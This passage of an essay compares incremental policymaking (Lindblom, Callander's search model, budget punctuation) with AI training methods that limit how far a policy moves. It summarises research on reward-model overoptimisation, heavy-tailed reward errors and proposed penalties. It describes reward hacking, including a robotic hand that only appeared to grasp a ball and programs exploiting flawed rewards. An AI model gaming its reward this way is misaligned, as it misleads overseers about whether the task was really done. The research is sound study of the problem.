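Limiting how hard a program pursues a flawed goal can also produce gains. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable program with a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause catastrophe, and that the right limit on its capabilities both prevents this and yields valuable results. An untrained robot falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal. The argument concerns settings where almost all possible outcomes are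 much worse than the present, which is less plausible for a program that can decide only whether to visit people.

### Where the true reward peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far a program can be optimised for a flawed reward before further optimisation does harm. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the comparisons to train smaller proxy models to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to maximise a proxy's score and scored its answers with the gold model.

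The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, this formula fits the gold score under reinforcement learning:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the results are:

| KL divergence from the initial policy | Gold score |
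|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1.00 |
| 4 nats | 1.31 |
| 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| 16 nats | 1.23 |
| 36 nats | 0.62 |
| 64 nats | −0.32 |

The researchers also studied a simpler method, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. They chose a formula for its results using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues explain the pattern with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some high scores are due to chance errors, so selecting for the score partly selects for luck. That alone would make the gold score rise more slowly, but would not make it fall. The fall probably comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops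 helping.

A penalty on KL divergence did not solve the problem. At any given distance, training with the penalty led to the same gold score as training without it. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping sooner, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Developers also cannot avoid the problem by doing without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's choices.

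More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the true gain in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With p at 1%, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the highest possible gain from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations and the largest useful K from 2.6 to 8.7 nats. In experiments over the same range of M, the best true reward closely followed this pattern of slowing growth.

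A developer who wants to stop at the peak has to know where it is. Gao and colleagues could find it because they had the gold model. An office would need a separate check on its results, such as detailed interviews with a random sample of claimants.

### Large errors at a tiny distance

KL divergence can fail even as a measure of how far it is safe to go. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. An office's reward might have such errors if it counted money saved and a misplaced decimal point could record a saving of millions.

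A program can exploit these errors by making a huge one slightly more likely. If it gives a probability of 10/t to errors larger than t, its expected reward rises by about 10 points or more, however large t is. The table shows the divergence this requires when the original chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is exp(−t), which is not:

| Error larger than | New probability | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, exponential errors | Rényi divergence, heavy-tailed errors |
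|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 | 20.7 |

If errors are heavy-tailed, the program can gain its 10 points with almost no divergence from the original policy, and it can gain 10,000 the same way. But if true benefits are not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the original must produce nearly the same average true benefit.

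The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together when a developer uses an ordinary penalty. They think the failure is more likely if the developer caps the divergence, because the program can then raise its reward by making rare errors more extreme instead of improving its ordinary answers.

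Researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would diverge from the reference policy by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points in average reward. The search could have missed higher-scoring text because there are far too many possible texts to check them all.

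Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, true benefit can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Real errors are probably not independent of quality. If a reward model makes its largest errors on mediocre answers, the highest scores will go mostly to mediocre answers, even if the model is right on average at every level of quality. This could explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

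### Remedies tested since 2025

The table's last column uses Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of 1 plus the χ² divergence. This Rényi divergence gets larger as the exploited error gets rarer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

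They also tested it. Ordinary reward models seemed light-tailed to them too, so they made the tails heavy by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the ranking of answers. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, whereas it rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. They found a similar difference when a program deliberately searched for flaws in a reward model. But every version used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

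Other researchers have worked on the reward itself or on detecting its misuse. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the occupancy approach of Laidlaw and colleagues with robust optimisation, which accounts for unfavourable possibilities instead of relying on a single estimate. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that answers exploiting a flawed reward were outliers in its reward model's internal representation, across 15 datasets and four language models. Developers could use such outliers as a warning sign.

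The simplest remedy for heavy tails is to cap the reward. Programs that learn Atari games often count any change in score as at most one point. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce a new error into the reward. A stock-trading program with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. Similarly, a benefits office that capped the harm it counted from any one decision might treat an eviction as no worse than a late payment.

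### Revising the goal

Defenders of preference learning can reply that nobody has to fix the goal for good. Developers can collect new judgements on the program's latest answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing the same total distance into k rounds:

extra gold score = b × d × ln k

With the constants used above, a program that travels 16 nats in one round scores 1.23. With four rounds, it would score 4.0. The researchers did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the values of d add up across rounds. Fresh judgements also don't remove the error that comes from selecting for luck.

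This reply answers the objection that the goal is frozen, but much depends on whose judgements the developers collect. Labellers usually choose between two model-written answers to questions the developer has selected. They may also prefer an answer that only looks right. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Gao and colleagues could not study such mistakes because their gold model was correct by definition.

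Reward models also tend to treat disagreement as noise. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(B's reward − A's reward))

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer approval without a visit, and 40% prefer a visit because they would need help with the form. The model gives approval without a visit an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If a program maximises this reward with a KL penalty of 0.1 points per nat, starting from the office's rate of 20%, it will approve about 94% of claims without a visit. Only about 6% of claims will then get a visit, although 40% of labellers preferred one.

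In one test, Aouad and colleagues randomly changed a third of the labels, and the reward models still learned useful rankings. That is reassuring if the labels are wrong by accident, but if a third of people consistently want something different, this kind of model cannot distinguish their preferences from mistakes.

Better design could fix some of this. The office could recruit claimants as labellers, learn separate rewards for different groups and invite written comments. It might then revise its goals more often than a legislature does. But a labeller who compares two ways of handling a claim still cannot propose that claimants choose for themselves, or ask why the office needs to save money on visits. To challenge the comparison itself, people also need a way to add options, change what the reward counts and demand a new round before the next step.

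### Taking turns with a shared reward

Some trust-region methods involve several agents, which looks more like mutual adjustment. In 2021 Jakub Kuba and colleagues developed a version of TRPO in which agents change their policies one after another, and each takes account of the changes already made. The method rests on an exact formula:

gain for the team = first agent's gain + second agent's gain given the first agent's change + …

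Suppose the claims desk could approve more claims without a visit, and the visiting team could make its visits shorter. Either change alone would gain the office 3 points, but together they would let through so many mistakes that it would lose 4. This loss happens if both units act at once, using old records. If the claims desk goes first, the visiting team can see that the office would now lose 7 points from shorter visits, and leaves them as they are.

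The guarantee that results never get worse depends on the agents sharing one reward. If the finance ministry gains 3 points from a change and claimants lose 4, they have no common score for judging whether the change is an improvement. Adding the two together would require somebody to decide how much a claimant's point is worth relative to the ministry's. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom thought that people's interests in liberal market societies ultimately conflict and that nobody can find a "correct" policy, so government has to consist of bargaining and mutual adjustment.

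The order of turns also matters more when the parties disagree. In the office, the team would have gained the same 3 points if the visiting team had gone first. Between a ministry and its claimants, whoever moves first may settle the matter in its own favour. Parties that disagree can also refuse to cooperate until they get something in return, whereas agents that share a reward have nothing to bargain for.

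### An AI that sets taxes

The tax system described earlier, in which a program searches for the rules that best reduce inequality, makes the difference clearer. Jakob Mökander and Ralph Schroeder, who proposed it in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, have officials first choose how to measure inequality, which tax rules the program may change and what data it may use. The program gives no weight to anything outside its goal and constraints.

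Suppose wealthy donors can deduct gifts to food banks from their taxable income. Ending the deduction would slightly reduce measured inequality, and a program that limits the size of each policy change would phase it out over several years. The food banks would then serve fewer meals, but the program's measure would not reflect this loss because free meals don't count as income. In a legislature, the food banks would object to the first small cut. Members would then have to decide how much income equality they would give up to keep the meals, a question they may never have considered before.

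Mökander and Schroeder also expect such a program to learn how taxpayers respond and to use what it learns to shape their attitudes. People might then support the program because it had changed their minds, so their support would be poor evidence that the policy was good.

A program that models disagreement may still give people no say in its goal. Mökander and Schroeder describe *The AI Economist* (2022), in which Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated taxpayers who learn to pursue their own interests while a planner learns to set taxes. The planner found policies that produced higher social welfare than standard ones. The taxpayers could respond to a tax by working more or less, but they could not dispute the planner's definition of welfare.

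The thought experiment also supports a case against bargaining. To use such a program, officials must write down exactly what they want, which gives the public something definite to challenge. Political deals can hide what officials want. In the old-age insurance example, the two sides never had to agree on what the insurance was for. Mökander and Schroeder also compare the United States, where lawmakers grant tax exemptions to please their supporters, with Sweden, which has few deductions and lets anyone find out what others pay. Many Americans suspect that everyone else gets a better deal, while research cited by Mökander and Schroeder finds that people trust institutions more where rules are clear and consistent. But Swedish politicians also negotiated their system, so bargaining doesn't have to end in a mass of exemptions.

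### Who gets to bargain

According to John Manley's *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), Lindblom's co-author Robert Dahl claimed in 1967 that a system with many centres of power would limit coercion, promote the consent of all citizens in the long run, and settle conflicts to the benefit of most, if not all, of the contending parties. But people who cannot organise may not be among those parties.

Suppose a new claim form costs each of 10,000 claimants 20 a year in lost time and saves a contractor 100,000. The claimants lose twice as much as the contractor gains, but few of them would go to a meeting over 20, while the contractor will send a lawyer. If the office, the ministry and the contractor all agree on the form, it passes Lindblom's test. Requiring everyone's consent would give claimants a veto, but it would also let the contractor block any later attempt to change the form back.

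Lindblom himself became much more worried about unequal power. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business holds a privileged position because governments depend on it for jobs and investment. Companies don't have to lobby as other groups do, since officials know what will happen if companies invest elsewhere. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* gives the example of Tesla's decision to build a factory in the German state of Brandenburg. Other states had wanted the factory, and politicians in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern argued afterwards about who was to blame for losing it. Elon Musk gained access to the highest political circles in Berlin.

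Lindblom also thought that business influences what people ask for, so politics often deals only with secondary issues. This influence weakens agreement as a test in the same way that a tax program does if it shapes citizens' attitudes.

Even parties with equal votes can depend on whoever sets the agenda. Wikisum notes that Lindblom's argument conflicts with later research on collective choice, which found that majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three parties rank three options for the office:

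| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants' charity | Keep visits | Fewer visits | Phone calls |
| Staff union | Fewer visits | Phone calls | Keep visits |
| Finance ministry | Phone calls | Keep visits | Fewer visits |

Two of the three prefer keeping visits over having fewer, two prefer fewer visits over phone calls, and two prefer phone calls over keeping visits. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so an official who controls the order of votes can choose the result.

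A goal fixed in advance can protect people who would do badly in bargaining. Mökander and Schroeder mention the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible, which a designer could add as a constraint. A benefits office could give extra weight to claimants who struggle with forms, whether or not any group speaks for them. But powerful groups can pressure whoever writes the reward, and that person may misunderstand what these claimants need. The office could pay for an independent adviser to represent claimants, with the right to inspect the reward, propose other measures and delay the next step until the office answers an objection.

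## Deciding whether small steps are right

An adviser who can delay the next step protects claimants from a bad change, but she also keeps them in the present arrangement longer. If that arrangement is bad enough, a small step may leave them worse off than a large one.

Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, described conditions under which small adjustments by many separate bodies lose their advantage over central planning. He argued that the logic of muddling through already implied these conditions, and used them to explain why some organisations centralise despite having complex tasks.

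That logic depends on several assumptions that don't always hold. It assumes that part of a change brings part of the benefit, but Sweden could not move its traffic from the left side of the road to the right one street at a time, so it switched the whole country in one morning in 1967. It also assumes that whoever makes a change will notice its effects. If twenty towns along a river each release a little more sewage, no town sees much harm from its own increase, but the combined sewage harms people at the river's mouth. Results also have to arrive before the next decision, and the benefits office's losses appeared too late for that. Finally, trial and error requires money for several trials, so a small agency that can afford only one new computer system can't buy three and drop the two that fail.

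Bendor (1995) expressed Lindblom's claims mathematically in *A Model of Muddling Through*. Officials in this model choose in each period between the existing policy and one alternative that comes from outside, according to Callander (2008) in *Searching for Good Policies*. Bendor first examined two of Lindblom's less controversial claims, that it helps to attack a problem repeatedly and to have several decision-makers work on it. Both claims hold if policy areas don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways, but both are wrong under other realistic kinds of conflict.

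For example, suppose one team at the benefits office works on speed and another on accuracy. The speed team makes a change that raises speed by 3 points but lowers accuracy by 4. The accuracy team then makes one that raises accuracy by 3 points but lowers speed by 4. Each change improved the measure its team was working on, yet the office is now a point worse on both. More rounds like this would make it worse still.

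Lindblom's best-known claim, that officials should search close to existing policy, held up even less well. Jonathan Bendor of the Stanford Graduate School of Business found it invalid in many plausible settings. He still recommends local search as one of several methods for hard problems, because people make more mistakes when they evaluate something radically different and find it easier to design variants of what they have. These are good reasons to start near existing policy, but there may be no good options there.

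### How far to go when knowledge runs out with distance

Callander's model gives an exact answer to how large a step should be. In it, all possible policies lie along a line. Officials know the general trend, such as that stricter rules tend to reduce errors, but actual outcomes vary randomly around it. They follow a Brownian motion, the jittery path of a particle in a fluid, with policy in place of time. Trying a policy reveals its outcome exactly and gives some information about nearby policies. Beyond the range of policies already tried, the variance of the outcome around the best guess grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest tried policy.

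Suppose the ideal outcome is 0, the present one is −10, and each unit of policy change improves the outcome by 1 on average. Voters' loss is the square of the distance from the ideal, so they now lose 100. After a step of size s, the expected loss is:

(10 − s)² + variance per unit × s

| Size of step | Expected loss if variance is 4 per unit | Expected loss if variance is 16 per unit |
|---|---|---|
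| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 85 | 97 |
| 2 | 72 | 96 |
| 4 | 52 | 100 |
| 8 | 36 | 132 |
| 10 | 40 | 160 |

Calculus gives a best step of 10 minus half the variance, which is 8 in the first case and 2 in the second. If the variance is 20 or more, the best choice is no change. More generally, with a trend of 1, voters should leave a policy alone whenever the distance between its outcome and the ideal is at most half the variance. Otherwise they should choose a policy whose expected outcome is half the variance short of the ideal.

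The best step therefore depends on how bad the present outcome is as well as on the uncertainty. If the present outcome were −100 and the variance 4, the best first step would be 98. A fixed limit on KL divergence is the same however bad the current policy is.

According to the theorem behind TRPO, a small enough step towards a predicted gain is always safe. This guarantee does not hold in Callander's model, where the benefit and the risk of a very small step both shrink in proportion to its size, so shrinking the step further does not lower the risk relative to the benefit. With a variance above 20, even the smallest step has a higher expected loss than staying put.

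Small steps can also mislead. With a variance of 4, a step of 8 in the right direction has an 8% chance of making the outcome worse. The chance rises to 31% for a step of 1 and 48% for a step of 0.01. An official who tries a tiny change and sees a worse result has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the direction was wrong.

This may be why governments have learned so much from some radical experiments. From 1979 to 1982, the US Federal Reserve tried to steer the economy by targeting growth in the money supply. The results were mixed and the Fed dropped the policy, but Callander cites the economist Benjamin Friedman's view that the episode was informative because it was so radical.

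However, the case for a large first step depends on knowing the trend. Suppose each unit of change is equally likely to improve the outcome by 0.5 or 1.5. The average improvement is still 1, but this uncertainty reduces the best first step from 8 to 6.4 when the variance is 4. If each unit is as likely to worsen the outcome by 1 as to improve it by 1, voters who care only about the next result should keep the current policy.

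### After the first result

Incrementalists advise correcting a step that turns out badly. In Callander's model, the best correction depends on the whole record and is not always a reversal. Suppose the variance is 4, and the first step of 8 takes the outcome from −10 to −12. Voters then do best to go 10 units further in the same direction, with an expected loss of 44, compared with 100 for going back. They should go back only if the first step produced an outcome worse than −26.

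With a variance of 16, the voters should go back if the outcome is worse than about −10.25. The first step of 2 has roughly a 35% chance of producing such a result. If it does, the voters return to −10 and stay there permanently, because they learn nothing new by repeating a known policy. Callander calls this getting stuck, and an unlucky early result can cause it even without lobbyists or irrational voters.

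The search narrows once a step overshoots the ideal. Suppose the variance is 4 and the first step of 8 takes the outcome to +6. Voters have now tried a policy on each side of the ideal, so a good policy must lie between them, and the uncertainty there is smaller. The best policy to try next is 5.1 units from the original, which is only 2.9 back from the last one. Later moves stay within this range, and voters become less willing to settle for a mediocre result. Small steps therefore suit a mature issue, where people have already seen policies fail in opposite directions. Early on, large steps are better in the model, contrary to the common advice to feel one's way before doing anything bold.

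Callander simulated 10,000 searches from each of ten starting points, with a variance of 4. Depending on the starting point, voters changed policy an average of 1.5 to 4.1 times before settling, and 17% to 50% of searches got stuck. Voters who started 10 units from the ideal ended with a smaller average loss than voters who started 5 units away, partly because voters with a tolerable policy were more willing to return to it.

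The assumption that these voters care only about the next period matters a great deal. Suppose the variance is 16, and an office can try one new policy for a year and then keep whichever of the two did better for nine more. A step of 4 has the same expected loss in the first year as no change, but over ten years its expected loss is about 580, compared with 630 for a step of 2 and 1,000 for no change. An office that looks ahead would therefore take the larger step here, because it can return to the old policy if the new one does worse. Callander did not solve the full problem for patient voters, but noted that some risk of getting stuck remains however little they discount the future.

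An election can add to the caution. In one extension of the model, people abstain if no candidate appeals to them enough. A risky policy then attracts votes from a narrower range of people than a known one, because even people who favor its likely outcome dislike the risk. If people abstain readily enough, the existing policy survives no matter how bad it is, even when most citizens agree on the direction of change.

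The recommended steps would often be too bold for a real office. In the model, voters see each outcome immediately and exactly, and can always return to an earlier policy without penalty. Delayed effects or irreversible damage would favour a smaller first step, or a trial in fewer places.

### When standing still makes things worse

Callander's voters can always return to the old outcome because nothing else in their world changes. Callander and Martin (2016) dropped that assumption in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*. They define policy decay as a decline in how well an unchanged policy works because circumstances have changed. For example, when cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century, the unchanged traffic rules did not suit them, and thousands of children died.

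Decay differs from a shift that helps some people at others' expense. If inflation erodes a minimum wage, low-paid workers lose and their employers gain, so the two sides may never agree on a correction. Decay hurts everyone, which makes agreement easier, but whoever drafts the repair can use it to gain something else, as when the new traffic laws favoured drivers over pedestrians.

Suppose a rule now stands at 1, a legislator wants it at 0, and the minister who proposes changes wants it at 2. The legislator's loss is the square of her distance from the rule, plus any decay. Once decay reaches 0.44, her loss under the old rule is 1.44. If she considers only the present vote, she will accept a fully repaired rule at 1.2, where her loss is also 1.44. In Callander and Martin's basic model, repairs like this gradually move policy to the proposer's ideal. Every step is small and wins agreement,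 so an observer applying Lindblom's test would find nothing wrong.

Delay is more likely when one side notices the decay first. The other side may then reject deals, and the problem builds up until a larger change follows. Callander and Martin found that slow decay is more likely to build up this way, whereas a sudden crisis gets a quick response.

Combining the two models shows why a decision to do nothing can be right at first and wrong later. With a present outcome of −10 and a variance of 20, no change is best. If every policy's outcome then worsens by 1 each year, the office will be at −15 after five years, and its best step will be 5. Similarly, if the benefits office's procedures assume that every claimant has an employer, then, left unchanged, they will work less well each year as more people find jobs through apps. A program that stays close to a fixed reference policy has the same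 weakness, because the reference may suit a world that has since changed.

Lindblom answered the complaint that small steps are slow. As Travelwest summarises it, the speed of change is the size of the steps multiplied by their frequency, so a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one. But to move that quickly, the benefits office would have to take each step before it had seen the delayed effects of the last one.

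Small changes may also become harder to undo as they pile up. Kawai, Lang and Li study rules that depend on one another, so that deleting one means deleting others. This makes policymakers more inclined to add rules than to remove them. If the benefits office exempted dying claimants from visits, then wrote an appeals procedure for the exemption, then set staffing levels for the appeals, a later manager who wanted to abolish visits would also have to undo all three of these small changes.

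### Budgets that stand still and then jump

Lindblom also claimed that governments proceed by small steps in practice. Jones and Baumgartner tested this on US federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005). They reasoned that if each year's budget is last year's plus many small, unrelated adjustments, a chart of the yearly changes should form a bell curve. Steady growth would move the centre of the curve without changing its shape.

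The actual budget changes, adjusted for inflation and measured as percentages, included far more tiny changes than a bell curve would contain, far fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones. Other researchers have found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

Jones and Baumgartner used simulations to explore why. They describe a distribution's shape by its kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when there are more extreme values. They combined five random indicators of how serious a problem was. When all five counted equally, the kurtosis was 2.94, close to that of a bell curve, even though none of the indicators followed one. When one indicator had 80% of the weight, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. Officials who focus on a single indicator, such as a party leader's slogan, will therefore tend to ignore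 most problems and overreact to a few.

They then added friction. In this simulation, a political system responds fully only when pressure passes a threshold, and any pressure it doesn't respond to carries over to the next period. Suppose pressure must exceed 3 units to get any response and grows by 1 unit each year. The government will do nothing for three years, then make a change of 4 in the fourth. With a high threshold and a partial response to weaker pressure, a million simulated periods produced a kurtosis of about 371. The result resembled the real budgets, although the real budgets had an even taller centre and fatter tails.

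Jones and Baumgartner conclude that simple incrementalism can't explain the budgets. The tall centre supports Lindblom's belief that officials usually change little. But they think the early incrementalists "told only half the story", because ignored problems accumulate and eventually force a large, sudden change.

The test is a weaker check on the size of changes than it may seem. A government that raised or cut budgets by 50% in a typical year would pass it if the changes formed a bell curve. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* also questions whether the shape of the distribution can distinguish the rival theories, since the argument assumes that the pressures on government have constant variance over time. Suppose changes follow a bell curve within each year, with the same average every year, but have five times the standard deviation in half of the years. The pooled changes will then have a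 kurtosis of 5.6. Fat tails could therefore result from turbulent years rather than neglected problems.

Even if Lindblom was wrong about what governments do, he could still be right about what they should do. An incrementalist can say that budgets change abruptly because officials fail to make small corrections in time, so the abrupt changes are not evidence against small steps. But if institutions block small corrections, advising officials to wait for one may amount to advising them to do nothing until the next crisis. Those institutions also change. Lewallen (2024), in *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, argues that reforms in Congress during the 1990s made committees more partisan and majority leaders stronger, disrupting many of the processes behind incremental lawmaking.

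Vital City's recent *Incrementalism Beats YOLO* ("you only live once") defends the advice with examples of gradual reforms that worked. American states gradually raised the school leaving age, and each extra year of school increased earnings by 10% to 14%. In Chicago, a programme that taught teenagers to question their automatic reactions cut arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50%, but the effect faded. The city then backed a version that included mentors, and arrests were still down 39% after two years. The article contrasts these cases with China's one-child policy and American high-rise public housing, which the government spent billions to build and billions more to demolish.

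This comparison sets selected successes against selected failures, so it can't show which approach does better on average. One of the successes was also a big change for the families involved. In a randomised trial in 1998 and 1999, Mexico began paying mothers whose children attended school and had health checks. It then extended the programme nationwide, and more than 50 countries followed. The trial gave Mexico evidence about the whole change before most of the country adopted it. Vital City itself allows for radical action in an emergency, such as an asteroid heading for Earth.

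### Bounded updates that get stuck

Programs that improve by bounded updates can have a problem much like that of Callander's voters. A local optimum is a policy that is better than everything near it but worse than something further away. Suppose the benefits office would score as follows:

| Share approved without a visit | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 40% | 46 |
| 60% | 43 |
| 80% | 47 |
| 100% | 60 |

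The score jumps at the end because the office can only then close its visiting unit and spend the money on an all-evening phone line. If every step has to improve the score, the office will never leave 20%. Going straight to 100% would be a change of about 1.6 nats, 160 times a limit of 0.01.

Loosening the limit on policy updates can fail to help, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Guidance, Global Impact*. They used PPO to train a program on three levels of a video game. It could learn each level separately, but its performance collapsed when it had to learn them one after another. Neither a wider clipping range nor one that widened over time helped. Performance also collapsed with each of three fixed penalties on KL divergence and with one that shrank during training. The program's updates were large throughout, but their directions were inconsistent and they didn't add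 up to a new way of playing.

Liu and colleagues therefore changed the shape of the penalty. If r is an action's new probability divided by its old one, their basic penalty is proportional to:

½ × (1 − exp(−(r − 1)²))

For small changes this behaves like an ordinary squared penalty, but it levels off for large ones. The table shows how strongly each penalty resists a further increase in r, starting from the office's 20%:

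| New share approved without a visit | r | Resistance from a squared penalty | Resistance from the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 34% | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 3 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.00 | 0.0004 |

The penalty is meant to discourage aimless small changes while letting a program move far from its earlier policy if it keeps finding strong evidence for an action. The full method averages the penalty over several recent versions of the policy so that the program isn't tied to an outdated one.

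In tests where simulated robots learned a series of different movements, the method beat strong alternatives by up to 25% at its peak. Another test used a game similar to Minecraft, in which programs usually settle into cautious mining. Ordinary PPO learned early to open treasure chests, which supply the equipment for fighting monsters, but kept mining. The new method learned to open chests slightly later, then switched to fighting and earned the highest score. It also did best on four sets of maths problems with a small language model.

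The explanation is less well supported than the results. The penalty measures how far a probability has moved and doesn't account for the strength of the evidence, so it would penalize a large move caused by an error as lightly as a justified one. The method also keeps PPO's clipping, so it's unclear how often training reaches the range where the new penalty fades. In the video game, two penalties that keep growing with distance also improved on ordinary PPO. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the design rests mainly on experiment and intuition, and they haven't tested it on large language models.

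The experiments suggest that the size of a limit is only part of the problem. A government that removed every obstacle to large reforms could still spend years reversing its own decisions, as the speed and accuracy teams did.

### Choosing between a small step, a large trial and no change

An office that has to choose could ask:

- **How far is the present result from an acceptable one, and for whom?** An average can hide the answer. An office that pays most people within a week may have little reason to experiment on them, while the few who wait for months have much more to gain from a bold change.
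- **How quickly does knowledge run out?** If a neighbouring country already approves 60% of similar claims without a visit, its results may make a large change less of a leap. If nobody has tried anything like it, the range of possible outcomes is much wider.
- **Would half the change work?** If the benefit appears only when the office closes its visiting unit, a small step will look like a failure. A few districts would have to make the whole change.
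- **Would the office notice the result of a small step, and could it go back?** A step too small to measure is a poor experiment, while a change that costs people their homes is a poor trial even in one district.
- **What will happen if nobody acts?** The office should compare each option with where the present policy is heading, because this year's results may already be better than next year's.

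Trying a large change in a few places can raise the expected loss much less than making it everywhere. In Callander's example with a variance of 16, a step of 8 raises the expected loss in the first year from 100 to 132. If only a tenth of districts take that step, the average across all districts rises to about 103, and the office still learns how the larger change works. This assumes that the other districts would respond in the same way and that the change, unlike Sweden's, doesn't depend on everyone making it together.

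For the benefits office, the answers may differ between groups of claims. If experienced officers already handle claims from ordinary employees well, and past changes had unpredictable results, the office may do best to leave that procedure unchanged. For claims from app workers, where the old procedure fits badly and is getting worse every year, it could test a completely new one in two or three districts. A small step is most useful when a procedure is known to fail in both directions, such as a phone check that annoys claimants when it takes an hour and misses errors when it takes five minutes.

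If the office chooses no change, it should set a date to review the decision and choose which figures to compare. Otherwise, a slow decline may never give anyone a reason to reopen the question.
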